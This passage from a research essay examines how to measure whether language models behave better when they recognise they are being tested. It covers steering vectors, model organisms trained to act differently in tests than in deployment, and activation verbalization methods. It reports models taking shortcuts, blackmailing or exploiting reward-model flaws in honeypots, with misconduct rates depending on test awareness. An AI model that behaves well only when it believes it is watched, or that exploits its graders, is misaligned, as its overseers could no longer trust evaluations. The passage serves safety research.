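Here c is how much recognizing the test restrains the model, and d is any other effect the vector has on misconduct. The steered test measures the sum of c and d, but a developer needs c alone to predict behavior in deployment, because moving from a test to real use does not add a vector to the model's states.

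Suppose the log-odds of misconduct in an unsteered test are −4, a probability of 2%. Steering lowers r by 2 and raises the log-odds to −1, or 27%. Assume also that in deployment r really would be lower by 2 and nothing else relevant would change. The steered result is compatible with very different rates of misconduct there:

| Restraint from recognition, c | Direct effect of the vector, d | Misconduct in the steered test | Misconduct in deployment |
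|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 27% | 5% |
| 2.5 | −2 | 27% | 73% |

Steering with an unrelated vector of similar size shows whether disturbing the model is enough to cause misconduct. Random features caused none in Sonnet 4.5, which is good evidence against the idea that general damage explains the 8–9%. In GLM-5 the control vectors did change behaviour, so a result there would have to differ clearly from the distribution of effects produced by many unrelated vectors, each tried in both directions.

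Even if steering with many random features proves harmless, d remains unknown for the intended vector, because that vector's direct effect may come from its content. For example, Anthropic reports that the feature for fake or suspicious content responds to false statements and promotes words such as "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". A model needs much the same concepts to notice that a scenario is staged as to notice that someone in it is asking for falsified records. Steering against the feature could weaken both abilities.

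Testing vs. Conversation has a similar weakness. Subtracting it moves the model towards ordinary conversation with a user, which may make it more obliging whether or not it suspects a test. In Opus 4.6, Anthropic found the largest increases in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and smaller increases in deception and power-seeking that the model initiated itself. We would expect this pattern from a more obliging model, but a model that no longer suspected a test might also show it.

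A more direct check on d is to apply the same vector in a setting where the model doesn't suspect a test. Removing suspicion couldn't then explain any misconduct that follows. The financial-crimes evaluation of Sonnet 4.5 is the nearest published case, since the model mentioned testing in only 10% of runs, and steering never produced misconduct. This is evidence against the vectors pushing the model towards every kind of wrongdoing. They could still promote the kinds of misconduct in the honeypots, though, and the model may have had suspicions that it didn't express.

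When a vector stops the remarks without changing behaviour, several explanations are also consistent with the equation. The model may behave well for reasons unrelated to testing (c is near zero), it may still recognize the test without saying so (r has hardly changed), or a direct effect may cancel the loss of restraint. The oracle's results for Opus 4.6 make silent recognition a serious possibility. Simai and colleagues' gender edits also changed a model's output without removing the old value from its states.

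### Models trained to have a known answer

Nobody has an independent measurement of Claude's deployment behaviour to check a steered test against. Researchers can get such a measurement for a model they have trained to behave differently in tests and in deployment. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua describes making several such models in a project at MATS, a research training programme. They are model organisms, which are models that researchers give an unusual trait to study it.

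Hua and colleagues used this approach in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, which supplied prompts for the Opus 4.6 vectors. They knew in advance how the model behaved in tests and in deployment, so they could check whether steering it during a test recovered its deployment behaviour, and it did. This is the best kind of evidence for the method because it compares a prediction from the edited model with what the original model does.

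One way to score such a comparison is

recovery = (unsteered test rate − steered test rate) ÷ (unsteered test rate − deployment rate)

Suppose a model is trained to end 90% of its answers with a summary in tests but only 10% in deployment. If steering lowers the rate in tests to 20%, it removes 70 of the 80 percentage points between the two, a recovery of 88%. If stronger steering lowers the rate to zero, recovery is 113%, and the steered test understates how often the model writes summaries in deployment. A researcher who knows the deployment rate can choose a strength between these two, but one who doesn't has no reason to prefer the weaker steering to the stronger.

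Anyone testing a new model is in that position. Anthropic chose its steering strengths by how much the model could be steered before its text became garbled, and a model steered that strongly may not act as it would in deployment. Sonnet 4.5's highest rate on the honeypots might have been 3% at a lower strength, or 15% at a higher one, with more garbled transcripts to discard.

Training a model to behave differently when tested also creates a strong link between its recognition of a test and its behaviour, so c in the equation is large by design. If recognition developed as a side effect of ordinary training, the link may be weaker and spread over many directions. Anthropic suspects that both recognition of tests and the tendencies behind good behaviour are complex and multidimensional in Sonnet 4.5, and offers this as a reason why its vectors had such different effects.

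The choice of trained behaviour matters too. Few vectors are likely to directly affect a habit as arbitrary as ending with a summary, so d will usually be small. A vector for ordinary conversation is much more likely to directly affect whether a model complies with a harmful request. Success with an arbitrary habit therefore doesn't test for the error that would most harm a safety evaluation.

Some evidence suggests that prompts that produce a reliable vector in one model may produce a weak or ambiguous one in another. Anthropic found that in Opus 4.6, the vectors built from Hua and colleagues' prompts had much smaller effects in the audits than Testing vs. Conversation did. In GLM-5, the vector from those prompts had about the same effect on blackmail as the vector about a bookshelf.

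It would help to train a model to recognize tests but behave equally well in tests and deployment. Steering it against recognizing tests should not change its behavior, so any misconduct would be a false alarm. Repeating this with several vectors would give an estimate of d for each, which unrelated sentences can't provide. The estimates would come from only one model, but a vector that caused false alarms there would be a poor choice for testing others.

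### Changing the prompt instead

Researchers can also influence whether a model expects a test by adding text to its prompt, which keeps the model's internal states among those that real inputs produce. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a honeypot task saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took an illegitimate shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, did so in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it.

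The comparison is a clear sign that Fable 5.2 behaves differently when told about a test, although it comes from a single environment and peralice calls the work very tentative. The line added to the prompt could also affect behaviour directly, since mentioning that someone is measuring behaviour may remind the model to follow the rules as well as inform it of a test.

The line also makes a model that may already suspect a test more suspicious, whereas predicting its behavior in deployment requires removing the suspicion. If Fable 5.2 suspected a test in some of the runs without the line, and took fewer shortcuts in those runs as a result, its rate of shortcuts in an equivalent real task would be higher than 34%. Telling a model that a test is a real task might not help, since a suspicious model has no reason to believe it. Steering is attractive mainly because it doesn't depend on persuading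 the model.

The need for a working method has grown as newer models show more signs of recognising tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use. Anthropic described the effects on behaviour so far as modest. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that by November, 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for recognition of tests, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

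A score of 6 or more is supposed to mean that the model's internal states connect the recognition to a concrete choice. An investigator and a judge model assign the score by interpreting readouts of those states. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect that recognition has on Mythos 5.2's behavior. Readouts alone can't provide that estimate, because they don't show what the model would have chosen without the recognition. Estimating the effect requires intervening on the model or its prompt, and the GLM-5 experiment shows how much the estimate can depend on the choice of vector.

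## Putting a hidden state into words by inserting it into another run

The activation oracle that Anthropic used on Opus 4.6 produces readable descriptions, but they also come from an edited run. The researcher patches a state from one run into a run on another prompt, and the second run produces the words. The first run can be ordinary, so the state can be natural, but the words may not describe anything that run computed.

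### From a state to a sentence

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, showed that a language model can produce such descriptions without extra training. One of their examples uses the open model Vicuna 13B and the name "Diana, Princess of Wales":

1. Run the model on the name and record the state of the last token, "Wales", at some layer.
2. Start a second run on a list of names with descriptions, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", that ends with the placeholder "x".
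3. At the same layer, replace the state of "x" with the recorded state.
4. Let the model continue the text.

The list sets up a pattern, so the model goes on to describe whatever the inserted state represents.

| Layer | Description |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | Country in Europe |
| 4 | Title held by female sovereigns in their own right or by queens consort |
| 5 | Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales (and later King) |
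| 6 | Diana herself, with her dates and a remark about her humanitarian work |

The state of "Wales" seems to incorporate more of the preceding words with each layer. The second prompt doesn't mention Diana, so her identity must have come from the inserted state. But the state may contain only enough to identify her, and the layers above the sixth may have supplied her dates in the second run. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this. Their method shows what the remaining layers can derive from a state, which may be more than the state contains.

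The second prompt can also interfere with the description. With "Paris Hilton", the model described the right person at layers 5 and 6, but from layer 7 it wrote phrases such as "Placeholder for a variable or concept". Inserting a state at layer 7 leaves the second prompt's "x" unchanged in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it. Someone who took these phrases literally would think that the model no longer represented Paris Hilton.

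### Do the descriptions contain privileged information?

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues call information privileged if researchers can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. A description can be accurate without containing privileged information. Suppose a hidden state comes from the words "United States" and the describing model answers "dollar" when asked about the currency. The describing model may have recovered the country's name from the hidden state and supplied the currency from its own knowledge, so it could give this answer even if the original run never computed anything about money.

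Li and colleagues tested Patchscopes and latent interpretation tuning (LIT), which trains the describing model to answer questions about hidden states. The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a baseline, they gave the same model the original text and the question but no states. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
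|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 38 | 27 |
| LIT | 64 | 61 |
| Text only | 64 | 68 |

A model can score this high on these questions without the states, so high scores are not evidence that a description contains privileged information. The descriptions may still contain some.

LIT could also plausibly be doing what the baseline does, because the states preserve enough of the text. Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the original text from the layer 15 states. It reproduced the text almost exactly from the states of all the tokens, and recovered the gist from a single state. For example, it turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". When an ordinary Llama model read the text reconstructed from all the states, it answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, the same as LIT.

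They then looked for questions that could not be answered from the text. They invented 72 people and trained a target model on their biographies, but did not show the biographies to the describing model. In the first version, the people's attributes fit their names, so Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked cricket. In the second, they shuffled the attributes, so Aziz came from France and liked skiing. In the third, the names and attributes were all made up, as with Gravos Brixuna from Veloria.

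LIT named the right country for 72% of people in the first version, 3% in the second and none in the third. When LIT read states from the model trained on shuffled biographies, 94% of its answers matched the countries from before the shuffle. It evidently based its answers on the names, although the target model had learned different countries.

The zero for the made-up world is harder to interpret because the states may have contained little information about countries for any method to describe. The target model could recall 86% of the countries when prompted for them, but the states came from the sentence "My name is" followed by a name, which doesn't require the model to recall a country. In a related experiment with at most ten options per attribute, a linear probe trained on such states was right in only 18% to 38% of cases.

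Li and colleagues also taught the made-up facts to the describing model instead of the target model. LIT then gave answers matching those facts in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, but none can reflect knowledge in the target model.

Patchscopes has a further advantage in such tests, because researchers insert the state at each layer in turn and count the result as correct if any of the generated texts contains the right answer. On the shuffled biographies, Patchscopes produced the right favourite sport 24% of the time, compared with 19% for a model given no states but the same number of attempts.

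### Descriptions from which the state can be rebuilt

Natural language autoencoders add a check that Patchscopes lacks. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained them at Anthropic for three Claude models. Each consists of two modified copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives a state in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the state. If h is the state, ĥ the rebuilt state and h̄ the average state, training minimizes the average of |h − ĥ|², and the usual score is

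variance explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) ÷ (average of |h − h̄|²)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average state, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and receives a higher reward the closer the rebuilt state is to the original.

This objective does not require readable English, so the researchers first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text, then penalized the verbalizer for drifting from that style. The score was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

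A high score is evidence that the description carries information about the state, since the description is the reconstructor's only input, but the description can still be false. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a sentence can identify a state while being wrong about what the state does. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that does not appear in the passage. If the reconstructor has learned to associate this title with texts about Korean history, the false claim still helps it rebuild the state.

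Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that the reward can also fail to distinguish descriptions with different meanings. Suppose description A fits the states (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally well, and description B fits (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally well. The best single guess for either description is (0, 0), with a squared error of 1, so both earn the same reward. Lek and colleagues propose training on the whole distribution of states that fit a description.

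### Testing the descriptions

The verbalizer and reconstructor might develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly, which is good evidence that the descriptions' ordinary meaning carries most of the information.

The tests for false claims were less favourable. A second model compared claims about the input text with the text itself and found a substantial share of them false. That share stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues report that unsupported details became more common as training improved reconstruction, though the descriptions also became more useful for predicting behaviour.

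Claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a single claim was true. These tests also cover only claims about the input, which can be checked against the text. There is no similar way to check claims about what the model intends or believes, including whether it suspects it is being tested.

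Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also tested how editing a description affected the target model's output. For the couplet about the carrot, the description of Opus 4.6's state at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt a state from each version of the description, and steered the model with the difference between the two states. About half the time, the line then ended in "mouse" or "house".

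The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn words into an effective steering vector. It is weaker evidence that the original description was true, because the difference between a text about rabbits and one about mice would probably steer the model towards mice even if the model had not been planning "rabbit".

The earlier rhyme experiments on Haiku 3.5 amplified features by large multipliers. In a related experiment, replacing Haiku's state at the line break with the state rebuilt from the edited description consistently led to "mouse" without amplifying a feature. The same replacement had no effect in Opus 4.6, perhaps because its plan is at another layer or spread over several tokens.

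Another edit did not name the desired output. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, which increased odd answers more than a random vector did. They conclude the description had captured a belief that comes before the choice of number. Šekrst and Geld suggest the vector may instead act like an added instruction that even numbers are penalized. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

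The most convincing support comes from a correct prediction about the training data rather than the model itself. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the descriptions mentioned that language well before the answer began. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples.

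### Secrets that only the target model knows

The verbalizer's own knowledge remains a problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the models that score its answers. Its training documents attributed these flaws to a fictional Oxford study. The descriptions sometimes named that study, although the text used to train the autoencoder never mentioned it. But the verbalizer started as a copy of this model, so it had also learned from those documents. The descriptions therefore reveal what the model learned, which is useful in an audit, but not necessarily what was in the state.

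A stricter test is to apply a verbalizer trained on the original model to an altered version of it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this with *Taboo* models, which have been trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Models with different secrets receive the same prompt, so reconstructing the prompt can't reveal the word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the difference between the states of the altered and original models, and recovers the word for most of the models tested. This is evidence of privileged information, provided the states are taken before any hints from which a reader could guess the word.

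### Asking a model whether it notices an inserted concept

Researchers rarely know the correct description of a natural state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoids this problem by inserting a known concept and asking the model itself to report it. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's state just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average state for 100 other words.

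Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. He added the vector to the states at one layer from just before this question until the end of the answer. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent and the model claimed to notice a thought about the right concept before mentioning that concept in any other way. Requiring the claim to come first excludes cases where the model infers the concept from its own words.

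Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. This figure is somewhat inflated, because Lindsey chose that combination after trying several layers and four strengths. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one. If the true false-alarm rate were 3%, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in 100 trials.

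The result depends heavily on the layer and strength of the injection. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, success peaked about two-thirds of the way through the model. Injections at later layers sometimes made the model mention the concept without identifying it as injected. Strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well, while strong injections could make answers incoherent. The model detected no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it detected only 9 in 100.

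An injection might make the model more likely to say yes to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors during 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, and the model did not say yes more often. The wording of the prompt had a larger effect on the results. When the prompt was only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injection.

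### Does it extend to states the model produced itself?

These experiments show that an inserted concept can cause a correct report, but not that the model could report the same concept if it had arisen in an ordinary run. An injected "bread" doesn't fit a conversation about neural networks, and the model may detect only the mismatch. A component could compare the state with what would be expected from the context and make "yes" more likely when the two differ enough. It would pass Lindsey's test but stay inactive when the model represents bread during a conversation about baking.

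Lindsey considers an anomaly detector a possible mechanism for noticing injected concepts. The model would need little more to name the concept, since a vector for "bread" makes it talk about bread anyway. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) likewise accepts that models detect injections, but asks whether they represent their own states or merely react to an irregularity.

Experiments on open models suggest that detecting an injected concept and naming it are largely separate abilities. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found moderate detection rates with no false alarms. In the circuit it describes, some features promote the default answer "No", and an injection activates earlier features that suppress them. Later layers identify the concept through mostly different mechanisms. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) scored the two abilities separately in Qwen and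 Llama models, and argues that these models detect that something is wrong but can't reliably say what, and often guess common words.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters could detect an injection after it had ended, even though the model wrote no text while the injection was active. The model therefore can't have inferred the injection from text that the injection had altered, but the states it detected were still artificial.

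Lindsey acknowledges that injection creates conditions that never occur in training or deployment, so it is unclear how the results carry over to more natural settings. One experiment comes closer to ordinary use by prefilling, or writing part of the model's answer for it, which users can also do. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but prefilled an unrelated answer such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident.

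The model could judge whether it had meant to say the prefilled word by rereading the sentence and inferring what it would have said, or by using what it had computed before the answer. To test which it does, Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" into the model's states for the sentence, before the prefilled word. Opus 4.1 then claimed more often that it had meant to say "bread", and sometimes made up a reason. Injecting the vector after the prefilled word had no similar effect. The most effective layer was just over halfway through the model, earlier than in the detection experiment, which suggests a different mechanism.

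This question doesn't ask the model to look for anything unusual, and the model disowns prefilled words even without an injection. But the evidence that it consults its earlier states still comes from edited runs. Injecting into the sentence may also make "bread" seem a natural association when the model rereads the sentence. Lindsey checked that the model could still repeat the sentence, but it might do so even if the words' associations had changed. A more natural test would patch in states from a run in which the model chose "bread" itself, and compare them with states from a run in which it chose another word although "bread" fit equally well.
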